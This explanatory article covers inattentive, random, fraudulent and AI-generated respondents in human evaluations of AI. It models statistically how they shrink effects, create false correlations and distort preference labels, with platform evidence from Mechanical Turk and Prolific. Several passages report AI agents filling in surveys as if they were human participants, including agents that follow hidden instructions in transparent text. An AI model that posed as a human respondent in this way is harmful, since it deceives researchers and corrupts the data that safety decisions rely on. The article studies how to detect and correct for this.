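# Inattentive and random respondents in human evaluations of AI

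## Where human answers enter AI evaluation, and how they go wrong

In a human evaluation of AI, researchers ask people to judge an AI system, predict its behavior or work with it, and treat their answers or performance as measurements. Developers train models on these measurements, and companies and governments use them to decide whether a model is safe to release. Researchers recruit and pay many participants through online platforms, and some of these participants do not read the questions. A careless respondent answers without reading or thinking enough for the answer to be informative. A random respondent is the extreme case, whose answers have no connection with the question.

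### Three kinds of study

In preference labelling, a person reads a prompt and two replies, such as a full page on descaling a kettle and a three-line version, and picks the better one. (Some studies ask for a rating of a single reply instead.) Developers collect many of these choices, called preference labels, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. They conclude that people prefer the kind of reply that was chosen, so the model should give more of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that this conclusion assumes that the person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the labels of people who disagree recovers the truth.

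Simulatability studies measure how well a person can predict a model's output, usually with and without an explanation from the model. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question, a language model's answer, and a follow-up question. For example, the first question might be "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" and the follow-up might be the same question about a sports car. The volunteers guessed the model's answer to the follow-up, first without and then with its explanation of its first answer. They were right 61.4% of the time without explanations and 63.4% with them. Researchers take such a gain as evidence that explanations help people understand a model. Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

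An uplift trial compares people's performance on a task with and without access to AI. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 77 novices chatbots and the internet, and another 76 the internet only. Both groups spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four people in the chatbot group and five in the internet-only group finished the core tasks. On computer-based biology tasks, by contrast, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. Both studies test whether a model makes an untrained person more capable of something dangerous. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the results of such trials inform deployment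 decisions, safety thresholds and public policy, so a trial that misses a real effect could help a dangerous capability pass a safety review.

### Eight ways an answer goes wrong

*Methods for the detection of carelessly invalid responses in survey data* recounts that for many years researchers called all inattentive participants "random responders" and pictured them flipping a coin or rolling a die. Most bad answers are more systematic than that. Systematic errors push results in one direction, rather than scattering them as random errors do, and can produce a false finding.

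| Failure | What happens | Trace in the data | Random or systematic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random clicking | The participant picks options without regard to the question | Accuracy at the level of guessing; answers to a repeated item disagree | Random |
| Straightlining | The participant gives the same answer many times in a row | Long runs of one option, even across items with opposite meanings | Systematic |
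| Doing the minimum | The participant stops at the first acceptable answer | Too many early options, midpoints and "agree" answers; terse text | Mostly systematic |
| Misunderstanding the task | The participant works carefully on a different question | Consistent errors, sometimes worse than guessing | Systematic |
| Non-attitude | The participant has no opinion but answers anyway | Answers that change from one occasion to the next | Largely random, though wording can sway it |
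| Fraudulent or duplicate account | Someone lies about being eligible, or takes part repeatedly | Implausible backgrounds, near-identical entries | Systematic |
| AI-assisted answer | A human takes the answer wholly or partly from a chatbot | Long, even, fluent text | Systematic |
| AI agent respondent | Software completes the study with no human answering | Coherent answers, odd typing, few blank fields | Systematic |

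To answer a survey question properly, a person has to read it, search their memory, form a judgement and fit that judgement to the options on offer. *More than just noise* (Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan, 2026) uses the survey researchers' term "satisficing" for cutting these steps short, and treats carelessness as the extreme form, in which the participant has given up on the content altogether. The same person can move in and out of carelessness during one survey. *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles* adds that the cause may be a lack of motivation, a lack of attention or both, so a distracted participant may have meant well.

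How careless respondents answer matters more than what we call them. If they drift towards the midpoint of every scale, two unrelated questionnaires will appear to correlate, because the same people score near the middle of both. When Ertuna and colleagues compared attentive and careless students at a Turkish university, the careless students' ratings had a shifted baseline, which fits a habit of agreeing with whatever the item states and would not result from random answering.

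Straightlining is easy to spot but often over-diagnosed. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* distinguishes perfect straightlining, where all the answers in a series are identical, from partial straightlining, where they are unusually similar. It also warns that similar answers can be honest when the questions concern the same underlying thing. Including items with opposite wording helps separate honest answers from inattentive ones. A participant who strongly agrees that a chatbot is reliable, and then strongly agrees that it is unreliable, has probably not read both items.

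Whether a habit biases the result also depends on the design. Take an annotator who always clicks the reply on the left. If the better model's replies always appear on the left, this person inflates its score, and if the software shuffles the sides, the same clicks amount to tossing a coin. *Users as Annotators* (2025) builds the coin-tossing case into a formula. Let *p* be the probability that a careful user picks reply A, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 (tossing a fair coin) to 1 (fully careful). Then

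P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(*p* − 1/2).

With *p* = 0.8, a half-attentive user (η = 0.5) picks A 65% of the time. The formula also works for users who click the left reply by default, provided the sides are shuffled. It doesn't cover users who skim and pick the longer reply, because shuffling doesn't remove that bias, which trains the reward model to score longer replies higher.

Respondents who misunderstand a task may still be paying attention. Hong and Roth told their volunteers to predict the robot's answer, not give their own. Someone who missed that instruction would still read every question but answer with their own view, so they would score well where the robot agreed with them and badly where it did not. An explanation could improve their score only by changing that view.

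Non-attitudes are a different problem, because the participant may have understood everything. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work on public opinion, which found that many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. In their own example, from a preference dataset, one annotator rated the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They call this a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to prefer. Inattention could produce the same ratings, but they respond that such inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks (items with a known right answer, which show whether someone is reading). That makes it hard to attribute every inconsistency to inattention, although passing a check shows only that the annotator was reading at that moment.

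### Fraud and software

Some participants should not be in the study at all. *Let's Talk aBOT Scam Online Survey Completions in Health Behavior Research* distinguishes between bots, scammers who falsely claim to be eligible, and saboteurs who want to damage the project. These groups are hard to tell apart in practice. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an investigation by the researcher Leib Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people in other countries with little English, and that people were buying and selling worker accounts for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. A scammer may answer carefully and still distort the result by belonging to the wrong population. Duplicate accounts cause one person's answers to be counted several times, which makes the study look more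 precise than it is.

Participants can now get AI help with an answer, or an AI agent can complete the whole survey, and people often treat these two failures as one. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* uses "LLM Pollution" for any involvement of a language model in a task meant to measure human responses. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object to this kind of grouping. They distinguish between people who get help with an answer, agents that complete a survey after a human gives them the link, and agents that maintain their own accounts on a recruitment platform with no human involved. They argue that the last is much harder to do and that nobody has shown it happening at scale. One author of their letter, which the journal PNAS rejected, works for the platform Prolific, and another used to advise it. The distinction is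 sound regardless of these ties, because help with one essay question may leave a participant's other answers intact, whereas an agent replaces the participant entirely.

Different uses of AI also leave different signs in survey answers. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) generated AI submissions to three surveys from before 2020 and compared them with the original human answers. Answers that a model wrote from scratch were about twice as long as human ones. When the model only polished a person's own words, length and content stayed the same, and style was almost the only sign of AI use. Agents imitating specific respondents could be distinguished by patterns across the whole form. On a mental-health survey they filled in 10 text fields where humans filled in 2, and on a survey of PhD students their answers varied in length about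 half as much as human answers did. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) found other differences between agents and verified humans, including that agents typed unnaturally and followed instructions in transparent text that only software could read.

This matters because the software answers differently from people. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Responses that failed their AI tests averaged 2.47, against 1.04 for the rest. On Mechanical Turk, the overall average was 2.33, compared with 0.86 among people they had surveyed in person, and it fell to 1.22 once they removed the flagged responses. Some of those responses may have come from humans who pasted in text, so agents may not account for the whole shift, but the flagged responses clearly raised the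 average. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) describe the underlying problem in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, noting that an agent can write fluently and at length about a shampoo it has never used.

### Disagreement and low skill

A good answer can look like a careless or random one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats noisy labels and ambiguous preferences as separate problems, since one user may like a detailed answer that another finds too long, and neither is mistaken. Whether disagreement suggests error also depends on what the researchers asked for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that Anthropic, in its early work, let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter them by how often they agreed. In such data, a minority label is not evidence of error, and removing frequent dissenters would exclude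 honest annotators along with inattentive ones. Other cases fall between error and honest disagreement. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third, and each could apply their own meaning consistently.

Low skill can also be mistaken for inattention. Almost no one finished the core tasks in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, yet 128 of the 153 participants attended at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions, which suggests that the work was hard. A ten-minute online quiz gives researchers no such record of effort. Close reading can even cause errors. Hong and Roth describe participants who guessed the robot's answer correctly, then switched to the wrong answer after reading a persuasive explanation that was irrelevant to the follow-up question.

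One answer is therefore very little evidence of what kind of respondent gave it, but several answers from the same person can be more informative. A careful novice gets the easy items right, and someone with an unusual taste gives the same answer when an item is repeated. A person without an opinion may answer factual items well and be inconsistent only on matters of taste, while a random respondent does badly on easy, factual and repeated items alike.

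### Reading a score

The chance level is the average score from guessing, which is 50% on yes/no questions, 25% on questions with four options, and practically zero on a task like growing cells in a laboratory. A participant who always clicks "yes" will instead score the share of questions whose right answer is "yes". Scores well below chance are also informative. Without explanations, Hong and Roth's volunteers were right only 36% of the time on follow-up questions that reversed an assumption in the original. Tossing a coin would rarely produce a score that low over 100 questions, so something was misleading people in the same direction, perhaps the habit of assuming that the robot would repeat itself.

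An average score does not show how accuracy varies between people. If a group scores 70% on yes/no questions, everyone may be 70% accurate, or two thirds may be 80% accurate and one third 50%, which is no better than guessing (2/3 × 80 + 1/3 × 50 = 70). With 40 questions each, individual scores would cluster around 28 in the first case, and around 32 and 20 in the second. With five questions each, chance variation would blur the two clusters into one. Even if there were a clear cluster around 20, a researcher could not tell from the scores whether those people were clicking at random or trying hard at a task that was too difficult for them.

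Researchers often express effects in standard deviations so that they can compare them across tests. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. If it is 10 points on some test, an effect of 0.27 standard deviations (written *d* = 0.27) is 2.7 points. Detecting a small effect takes many participants. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real, and researchers commonly aim for 80%. For *d* = 0.27 and the usual 5% threshold for significance, that takes about 215 people in each of two equal groups.

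A trial has little statistical power when few participants succeed. With four completions in one group and five in the other, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbot users were 0.79 times as likely to finish as the rest, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values compatible with the data) from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could therefore have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it.

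Uplift trials rely on randomly assigning who gets the AI. Otherwise, the people who choose to use it may be keener or more able, and their better results would not show that the tool helped. Hong and Roth's volunteers, by contrast, all worked without explanations first and with them afterwards, so the two-point gain also reflects practice and fatigue. Randomising also spreads careless people about evenly between the groups at the start, but it cannot keep the groups even as the trial goes on. If the participants without AI get bored sooner and start clicking through, their group will have a larger share of random answers, and part of the measured uplift will come from their boredom rather than from the AI.

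## Working out what random answers do to a result

How much damage random respondents do depends mainly on how many there are. The random share, written ε (epsilon), is the fraction of participants, or of answers, that is random. Suppose researchers show people a chatbot's answers and ask whether each one is right or wrong. Attentive participants judge a proportion *a* of them correctly, and random respondents get half right by luck. The whole group then scores

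observed accuracy = (1 − ε)*a* + ε/2.

This is the earlier formula for an annotator with attentiveness η, applied to a group, with ε = 1 − η.

### Shrinking effects and growing samples

Suppose 30% of participants answer two-option questions at random (ε = 0.3), and an explanation raises the accuracy of the attentive participants from 60% to 70%. Without the explanation, the attentive participants contribute 0.7 × 60 = 42 percentage points to the group's score and the random ones contribute 0.3 × 50 = 15, for a total of 57%. With it, the total is 49 + 15 = 64%. The random participants add 15 points both times, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 7. This shrinking of a measured effect towards zero because some answers carry no information is called attenuation. The measured effect is 1 − ε times the true effect, however many options a question has. With four options, the scores would be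 49.5% and 56.5%, still 7 points apart. If the share of random participants is the same for two models, their expected order also stays the same, but it is harder to establish.

The number of participants a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect it is designed to detect, so if a fraction ε of respondents answer at random, the study needs about 1/(1 − ε)² times as many participants.

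| Random share | A true 10-point gain appears as | Sample needed, compared with no random answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 points | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 9 points | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 8 points | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 7 points | 2.0 times |
| 50% | 5 points | 4.0 times |

If each person answers one question, detecting a rise from 60% to 70% with 80% power takes about 350 people per group. If 30% of respondents answer at random, the measured rise is only from 57% to 64%, and detecting it takes about 760 people per group. This is slightly more than the table implies because answers vary more when accuracy is closer to 50%. A team that planned for attentive participants and recruited only 350 per group would have about 48% power, so it would miss a real 10-point gain slightly more often than it detected one. With a perfect filter for random respondents, the team could recruit about 500 people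 per group instead of 760 and keep the 350 it needs.

Random answers weaken results from rating scales more. Suppose attentive people give two chatbots average ratings of 3.8 and 4.2 on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of 0.8, so the standardised effect (*d*) is 0.5. If 20% of participants choose a number from 1 to 5 at random, the averages become 3.64 and 3.96. The gap shrinks by a fifth, and the random ratings, which are spread over the whole scale, raise the standard deviation to about 1.04. The standardised effect therefore falls by more than a third, to about 0.31, and the sample needed rises from 63 people per group to about 165.

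Political scientists have derived the same attenuation formula for conjoint experiments, which closely resemble preference labelling. In these experiments, people choose between two profiles, such as two election candidates, whose features vary at random. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues, 2026) shows that effects shrink by the factor 1 − 2τ, where τ (tau) is the probability that someone's answer is the opposite of their real preference. A random respondent picks the wrong option half the time, so τ = ε/2 and 1 − 2τ = 1 − ε.

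To estimate τ, they reran eight published studies with new participants and repeated the first question at the end. People who had passed an attention check chose the same profile only 77% of the time on average, moments after first answering. None of the 9,472 respondents across all their surveys reported noticing a repeat. At 75% consistency, τ is about 0.15, which has the same effect as a random share of 0.3.

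Clayton and colleagues found little evidence that inattention explained the inconsistency, so that number should not be read as 30% of people clicking at random. When they asked people directly about their politics and repeated the questions a week later, between 87% and 97% gave the same answer, compared with about 80% on the candidate choices. Weighing several features at once seems to produce noise even in people who are trying. The cause of the noise makes no difference to attenuation, but it matters a great deal to anyone hoping to fix the problem by removing participants.

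The conversion from consistency to ε also depends on how random answers are spread across participants. Repeated answers will match 75% of the time if everyone answers about 30% of questions at random, or if half the participants answer every question at random and the other half are perfectly consistent. Effects shrink by about 30% in the first case and 50% in the second, and one repeated question cannot distinguish between them. If ε is known, dividing the observed effect by 1 − ε recovers the true effect, so an observed effect of 7 with ε = 0.3 becomes 10. The margin of error must be divided by the same number, so the correction removes the bias but does not restore statistical power.

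### Agreement between raters

Researchers often judge the quality of labels by how often two raters agree, and random answers reduce agreement faster than accuracy. Take two-choice questions on which attentive raters agree 80% of the time, and let 20% of raters be random. Both raters are attentive in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of pairs, and these pairs contribute 0.64 × 80 = 51.2 points of agreement. The other 36% of pairs include at least one random rater and agree half the time, contributing 18 points. Observed agreement is about 69%. In general, if attentive raters agree a proportion *A* of the time,

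observed agreement = (1 − ε)²*A* + [1 − (1 − ε)²]/2.

The square appears because a pair of raters is informative only when both are attentive. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement that is 0 at chance and 1 when raters always agree, falls from 0.60 to 0.38 in this example if raters use the two options equally often. Many researchers would consider labels respectable at the first value and poor at the second. But attentive raters who disagree 31% of the time would produce the same figures.

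### Rare answers

Random answers pull every percentage towards the chance level, which is 50% for a yes/no question. A true 60% changes little, but a true 1% can end up several times too high. Suppose a survey asks whether a chatbot's medical advice has ever put the respondent in hospital. If the true figure is 1% and 5% of respondents answer at random, the measured figure will be 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.45%. Nearly three quarters of the yes answers will be random, so a researcher who interviews the people who gave them will mostly be talking to people who never read the question. Random answers also distort comparisons, because a real doubling from 1% to 2% would appear as a rise from 3.45% to 4.4%.

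Careless people do not always split evenly between yes and no. If they say yes a proportion *c* of the time, and *r* is the true rate among everyone else, then

observed rate = (1 − ε)*r* + ε*c*.

With *c* = 1, the same 5% of respondents would push the hospital figure up to nearly 6%.

In November 2024, Mercer surveyed 11,114 US adults from an online opt-in sample, the kind that people join for rewards (*No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, 2026). Ten percent said they had visited the International Space Station. Eight percent said they had served on a Polar-class icebreaker, only two of which were ever built, and 6% said they used a social media platform that does not exist.

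These respondents leaned towards yes rather than choosing yes or no with equal probability. Before any screening, 7% of adults said yes to at least 10 of 15 other yes/no questions, many more than Mercer would expect from people answering truthfully. Someone tossing a coin would do that about 15% of the time, so coin-tossing alone could produce the 7% only if nearly half the sample answered that way. About 23% of the sample would then have claimed to have been in space. A smaller group that leaned strongly towards yes better fits both the 7% and the share who actually made that claim.

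Some careless respondents also lie about who they are, which concentrates the error in particular groups. Pew Research Center found in 2023 that bogus respondents disproportionately claimed to be young or Hispanic, and that survey errors for those groups averaged nearly twice those for the whole population. A researcher comparing how young and old people use chatbots could therefore find a difference that comes mostly from people who falsely claimed to be young.

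### Differences that carelessness creates

Attenuation is fairly benign, because it makes researchers too cautious about effects that are real. That reassurance depends on the random share being the same in the groups being compared. Differential carelessness, a random share that differs between them, can create an effect from nothing. Suppose attentive people score 70% in both groups of a trial. If ε is 0.3 in one group, it will score 49 + 15 = 64%. If ε is 0.1 in the other, it will score 63 + 5 = 68%. When true accuracy *a* is the same in both groups,

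false difference = (difference in ε) × (*a* − 1/2).

Here that is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percentage points. With about 2,200 people per group, this nonexistent effect would appear statistically significant four times out of five.

The formula implies that unequal rates of random answering distort a comparison most on easy questions, and not at all on questions so hard that attentive people are guessing too. If attentive people score 95%, the same random shares produce a false difference of 9 points. Random answering can also reverse a real effect. If a tool raises attentive accuracy from 70% to 74% but bores its users so much that 30% of them answer randomly, against 10% of the comparison group, the observed scores are 66.8% with the tool and 68% without. Clayton and colleagues recommend estimating the error rate separately for each subgroup, because correcting for it can enlarge, shrink or reverse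 the difference between two subgroups.

### Correlations that carelessness creates

Random answers can create a false relationship between two measurements even within a single group. Suppose researchers use a questionnaire to measure emotional dependence on chatbots and a test to measure the ability to spot a chatbot's mistakes, and the two are unrelated among attentive people. Someone who answers at random will score high on dependence, because few attentive people report any, and low on the test. Including such participants can make dependence appear to be linked to poor judgement.

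Let 10% of participants be careless, scoring on average two standard deviations above attentive people on dependence and two below them on the test. Their presence raises the group's average dependence by 0.2, so they sit 1.8 above the new average and the attentive participants 0.2 below it. On the test the positions are reversed. Covariance, which measures how far two scores move together, is the average product of these distances: 0.1 × (1.8 × −1.8) + 0.9 × (−0.2 × 0.2) = −0.36. In general, for two measures that are unrelated within each group,

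covariance = ε(1 − ε) × (mean difference on measure 1) × (mean difference on measure 2).

The correlation is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Mixing the groups has raised the variance of each measure from 1 to 1.36, so the correlation is −0.36/1.36, or about −0.26. In a study with 110 participants, it would have an 80% chance of being statistically significant. If careless people score the same as everyone else on either measure, the false correlation disappears.

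In *Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures*, Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues (2023) demonstrated the problem in psychiatry research. They recruited 386 people through Mechanical Turk and Prolific. The participants filled in questionnaires about symptoms such as depression and anxiety, then learned by trial and error which of three options paid out most often. Each questionnaire included an item to which some answers were impossible or very unlikely, and 85 people (22%) gave such an answer at least once.

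These 85 averaged 10.7 on the depression scale, against 4.8 for everyone else, and 10.2 against 3.9 on a scale for hypomania (a mild form of mania). On a questionnaire about pursuing rewards, where scores are spread more symmetrically, they averaged 16.2, against 15.7 for everyone else. Before anyone was removed, 13% of the sample met the clinical threshold for hypomania. Afterwards, 4% did, close to the 5% that population studies find.

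When Zorowitz and colleagues included everyone, depression, anxiety and hypomania scores correlated with almost every measure of performance on the learning task. Dropping the participants who had done no better than chance on the task barely changed this. That check excluded only 7% of the sample, and the participants who looked most suspicious on the task were mostly not the ones flagged by the questionnaire items. Dropping the 22% who had given improbable answers to those items removed many of the correlations, and the researchers concluded that all the correlations with depression were probably spurious.

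A smaller sample also produces fewer significant results, so the researchers repeated the analysis after removing as many people at random as they had removed for carelessness. Most of the correlations remained significant. A more serious objection is that depressed people may really be less attentive, in which case removing careless participants would remove people who are in fact depressed. To test this, the researchers gave questionnaires with attention checks to people with a clinical diagnosis of depression and to healthy volunteers. The patients failed in 10 of 45 sessions and the volunteers in 6 of 20. These samples are small, but they give no sign that depressed people fail the checks more often.

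When Zorowitz and colleagues resampled data with a fixed share of careless participants, false positives became more common as the sample grew, except at the lowest careless share. A larger sample narrows the margin of error around a correlation without moving the estimate closer to the true value, so a false correlation looks more certain. A second study, with 393 new participants and a harder task, also found spurious correlations, but this time screening on either the task or the questionnaires was enough to remove them.

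Straightlining can go further than random answering and reverse a correlation. Answers to "I talk a lot" and "I rarely talk" should be negatively correlated. If half the participants answer at random, a true correlation of −0.6 shrinks to −0.3, and adding more random answers cannot make it positive. Straightliners give both statements the same answer, so their answers are perfectly positively correlated. If a share *s* of participants straightline, and their answers have the same average and spread as everyone else's, the overall correlation is −0.6(1 − *s*) + *s*. It turns positive once *s* passes 37.5%, and at 50% it is +0.2.

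In *Why you shouldn't trust data collected on MTurk*, Kay (2025) had people rate 27 pairs of contradictory statements. Kay recruited 100 people from Prolific, 100 from CloudResearch's Connect platform and 1,000 from Mechanical Turk. Ratings of contradictory statements should be negatively correlated, and on Prolific and Connect most pairs were. On Mechanical Turk, over 96% of pairs were positively correlated, even though 600 of the workers there had completed more than 500 tasks with an approval rate above 95%.

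Kay tried removing people who answered in under two seconds per item, gave the same answer to more than half the survey in a row, or failed at least two of four instructed items such as "Choose strongly disagree for this item". None of these common checks solved the problem. In these data, people who said they were talkative also tended to say they rarely talk. A careless person can pass the check for repeated answers by alternating between "agree" and "strongly agree", which still produces similar answers to opposite statements.

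### AI-assisted answers

AI-assisted answers are usually not random, so they do not necessarily pull a result towards chance. If a share ε of answers in each group is AI-assisted, the observed effect is (1 − ε) times the effect among unassisted answers plus ε times the effect among assisted answers. If the treatment does not affect the chatbot's answers, the second term is zero and the ordinary attenuation formula applies. If the treatment has a larger effect on the chatbot's answers than on people's, the measured effect grows.

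Two published simulations reached opposite conclusions. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 Prolific participants in three studies and judged that about 9% had submitted text they could not have typed themselves. These participants scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. In the simulation, AI assistance at this level reduced observed effects by 10% and raised the required sample size by up to 30%. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, report that the underlying effect fell from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations when 10% of participants used AI, which equals the original effect multiplied by 1 − ε, where ε is the share of participants using AI.

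The other simulation comes from a letter by Westwood and Frederick (2026). According to Sehgal and colleagues, it projected that chatbot assistance with 4.4% of answers would inflate a result by 2.3 percentage points. If the rate of assistance were the same in every group, the assisted answers would have to differ from the human ones by about 52 points (2.3/0.044) to produce that effect. That could happen where a chatbot nearly always picks an option that people choose about half the time, but few questions are likely to meet this condition. Rothschild and colleagues also object that the letter did not include its questionnaire, sampling protocol or analysis, and that its rate of assistance is probably higher than a researcher would see after routine quality checks.

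The two simulations are compatible because one concerns a skills test that a chatbot passes easily and the other an opinion question on which it tends to give one particular answer. In both, the distortion is roughly proportional to the amount of AI assistance. Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use in about 1% of Prolific submissions. At that rate, the effect in the first simulation would fall only from 0.40 to about 0.396, and the result in the second would be inflated by about half a point. The rate may be much higher in studies whose tasks lend themselves to chatbot use.

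### Explaining a result away

When a study finds a disappointing effect, someone may suggest that the participants weren't paying attention. Rearranging the attenuation formula shows how many of them would have to be random for that to be the explanation:

ε = 1 − (observed effect / supposed true effect).

Suppose a study finds that explanations improve accuracy by 2 points, and a critic believes the true gain is 10. For the critic to be right, the share of participants who answered at random, ε, would have to be 1 − 2/10, or 80%. A true gain of 4 points would require 50%, and a true gain of 2.5 points only 20%. Inattention can easily explain why a study measured a slightly smaller effect than the true one, but an extraordinary share of participants would have to answer at random for a large effect to look tiny.

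The scores also limit how many people could have been guessing. If 80% of people are guessing on two-choice questions, the group cannot score above 60%, even if everyone else is perfect. So if the study's scores were 62% without explanations and 64% with them, the critic's account is impossible. At an observed 64%, the random share can be at most 72%, and the true gain at most about 7 points. If attentive people would realistically score 80% with the explanation, the random share is about 53% and the true gain about 4 points.

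The critic has a better argument if the study was small. An observed gain of 2 points might have a confidence interval that reaches up to 6, and only 40% of answers would then have to be random for the true gain to be 10. The calculation is therefore worth running on both the estimate and the upper end of the interval.

Random answers can produce a false gain only if one group gives more of them than the other. If random answers score 50% and attentive people in both groups would score 70%, a false gain of 10 points requires the shares of random respondents to differ by 50 percentage points, for example 60% in one group and 10% in the other. On an easier test, where attentive people would score 90%, a difference of 25 points is enough. A false gain of 2 points on that test requires a difference of only 5 points, which could easily arise if one group's task is duller than the other's.

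When the true effect is large and the groups are equally careless, the more common problem is a loss of statistical power. With 30% random respondents, a true 10-point gain will still show up as about 7 points on average, and a reader who looks at the estimate will see that the explanation probably had an effect. But if the sample size was planned for attentive participants, a reader who looks only for significance will conclude about half the time that the explanation did nothing.

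## How many careless respondents to expect

Researchers planning a study need an estimate of ε before they collect data, and people judging a published study often need one too. The best single guide is where the participants came from. The values below are reasonable starting points for a survey of 10 to 15 minutes, before the researchers exclude anyone.

| Source of participants | Starting value for ε | Range to try |
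|---|---|---|
| Prolific, or a pool that a company has vetted | 5% | 1–15% |
| Panels and marketplaces that pass on respondents from many suppliers | 15% | 5–30% |
| Mechanical Turk with the usual filters, 2018–2020 | 15% | 10–30% |
| Mechanical Turk without outside vetting, since about 2021 | 40% | 20–60% |
| Supervised in-person participants | 5% | 0–15% |
| Contracted annotators | No good basis for one | 0–30% |

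These are rounded judgements. Most studies report how many people failed a check, which is a different quantity, because random respondents sometimes pass by luck and attentive people sometimes slip. If random respondents fail with probability *m* and attentive ones with probability *s*, then

observed failure rate = ε*m* + (1 − ε)*s*.

We can't infer much about the share of random respondents, ε, from the failure rate on an attention check unless we know how often attentive people fail it. Suppose participants must choose a particular point on a five-point scale, so random respondents fail 80% of the time, and 10% of the sample fails. If attentive people never fail, ε is 12.5%. If 3% of them fail, it is about 9%, and if 8% of them fail, it is under 3%.

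### Mechanical Turk

Mechanical Turk once had a good reputation. *The Hidden Cost of Using Amazon Mechanical Turk for Research* (Saravanos, Zervoudakis and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which its workers paid more attention than participants recruited in traditional ways. In 2018, researchers noticed a wave of bad data, and many blamed bots. A 2020 blog post, *Fraudulent responses on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, summarises two investigations that traced much of the problem to people outside the United States who used VPNs, which disguise a computer's location, to enter studies meant for Americans and then clicked through as fast as they could. Their answers shrank treatment effects by perhaps 10 to 30%, the same reduction as if 10 to 30% of all responses had been random.

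The same post describes a new survey of 300 workers, which used several filters against suspicious accounts and locations. One question asked for the most important meal of the day and the reason. Twenty-eight people gave answers that looked wrong, such as "Sunday, because it is a day of rest", and two of them entered the same plagiarised text at the same time. Yet all 28 picked "eggplant" as the name for a picture of one, 27 followed an instruction to choose a particular option, and 26 followed one to tick two. In the main part of the study, they gave a good and a bad campaign advertisement nearly the same rating, while most other respondents rated them very differently. So about 9% of a filtered sample gave almost no useful data, and the usual multiple-choice checks would have missed almost all of them. The count rests on one researcher's impression of the answers.

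Saravanos and colleagues tried to recruit the best workers on the platform. All 564 held Amazon's "Master" status, had an approval rating of at least 98%, had completed at least 1,000 approved tasks and earned more than $22 an hour for the study. Even so, 126 of them (22.3%) failed at least one of three checks. Most of these, 94 people, failed an honesty check that required them to "strongly agree" both that they had paid sufficient attention and that their answers deserved to be used, so a modest person who chose "agree" failed. Only 31 people failed a logic check, which used statements such as preferring to eat fruit rather than paper, and 27 finished implausibly fast. Without the honesty check, at most 58 people (about 10%) would have failed, which is a better guide than 22.3% to the share who answered at random.

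High approval ratings kept out few bad workers because requesters approve most work. CloudResearch, a company that recruits and vets participants, assessed about 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers and blocked about 65,000 of them (39%). *Evaluating CloudResearch's Approved Group as a solution for problematic data quality* (Hauser, Moss and colleagues, 2023) tested the list by giving 900 people a battery of quality measures. Blocked workers performed at chance on several of them. Approved workers read more accurately, answered more consistently and reproduced classic psychology findings more reliably. Workers who met only the usual standard, a 95% approval rating and 100 completed tasks, generally fell between the two groups. Five of the six authors worked for CloudResearch, which sells access to the approved group, but this conflict of interest doesn't explain why blocked workers performed at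 chance on several measures.

The most alarming figure comes from Webb and Tangney (2022), who reported that only 14 of their 529 Mechanical Turk participants (2.6%) gave valid data and described these 14 as the only human beings in the sample. *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers* (Cuskley and Sulik, 2024) shows that most of the 529 never took part, since 193 were ineligible, 136 failed a quiz on the consent form and 44 abandoned the task. The quiz's 40% failure rate is within the 25% to 45% range found for such quizzes among in-person participants.

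That leaves 156 people, of whom 16 (about 10%) failed attention checks. Webb and Tangney removed most of the others for their completion times or for unusual answers to two open-ended questions, which together required respondents to write at least 20 sentences about themselves. Cuskley and Sulik point out that there is no established way to tell human from non-human answers to such questions, and that "I will get married" is a normal thing for many young people to write. The task could take 50 minutes and, by their estimate, paid about $6, so some of the odd answers may have come from people who were bored.

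Correcting the denominator alone raises the valid share only to 14 out of 156, or 9%. The rest of the rebuttal depends on rejecting the exclusions for speed and odd prose. Cuskley and Sulik have the better case there, since Webb and Tangney never showed that attentive people would have passed. But even Cuskley and Sulik estimate that about 40% of workers provide unacceptable data when researchers use Mechanical Turk without vetting.

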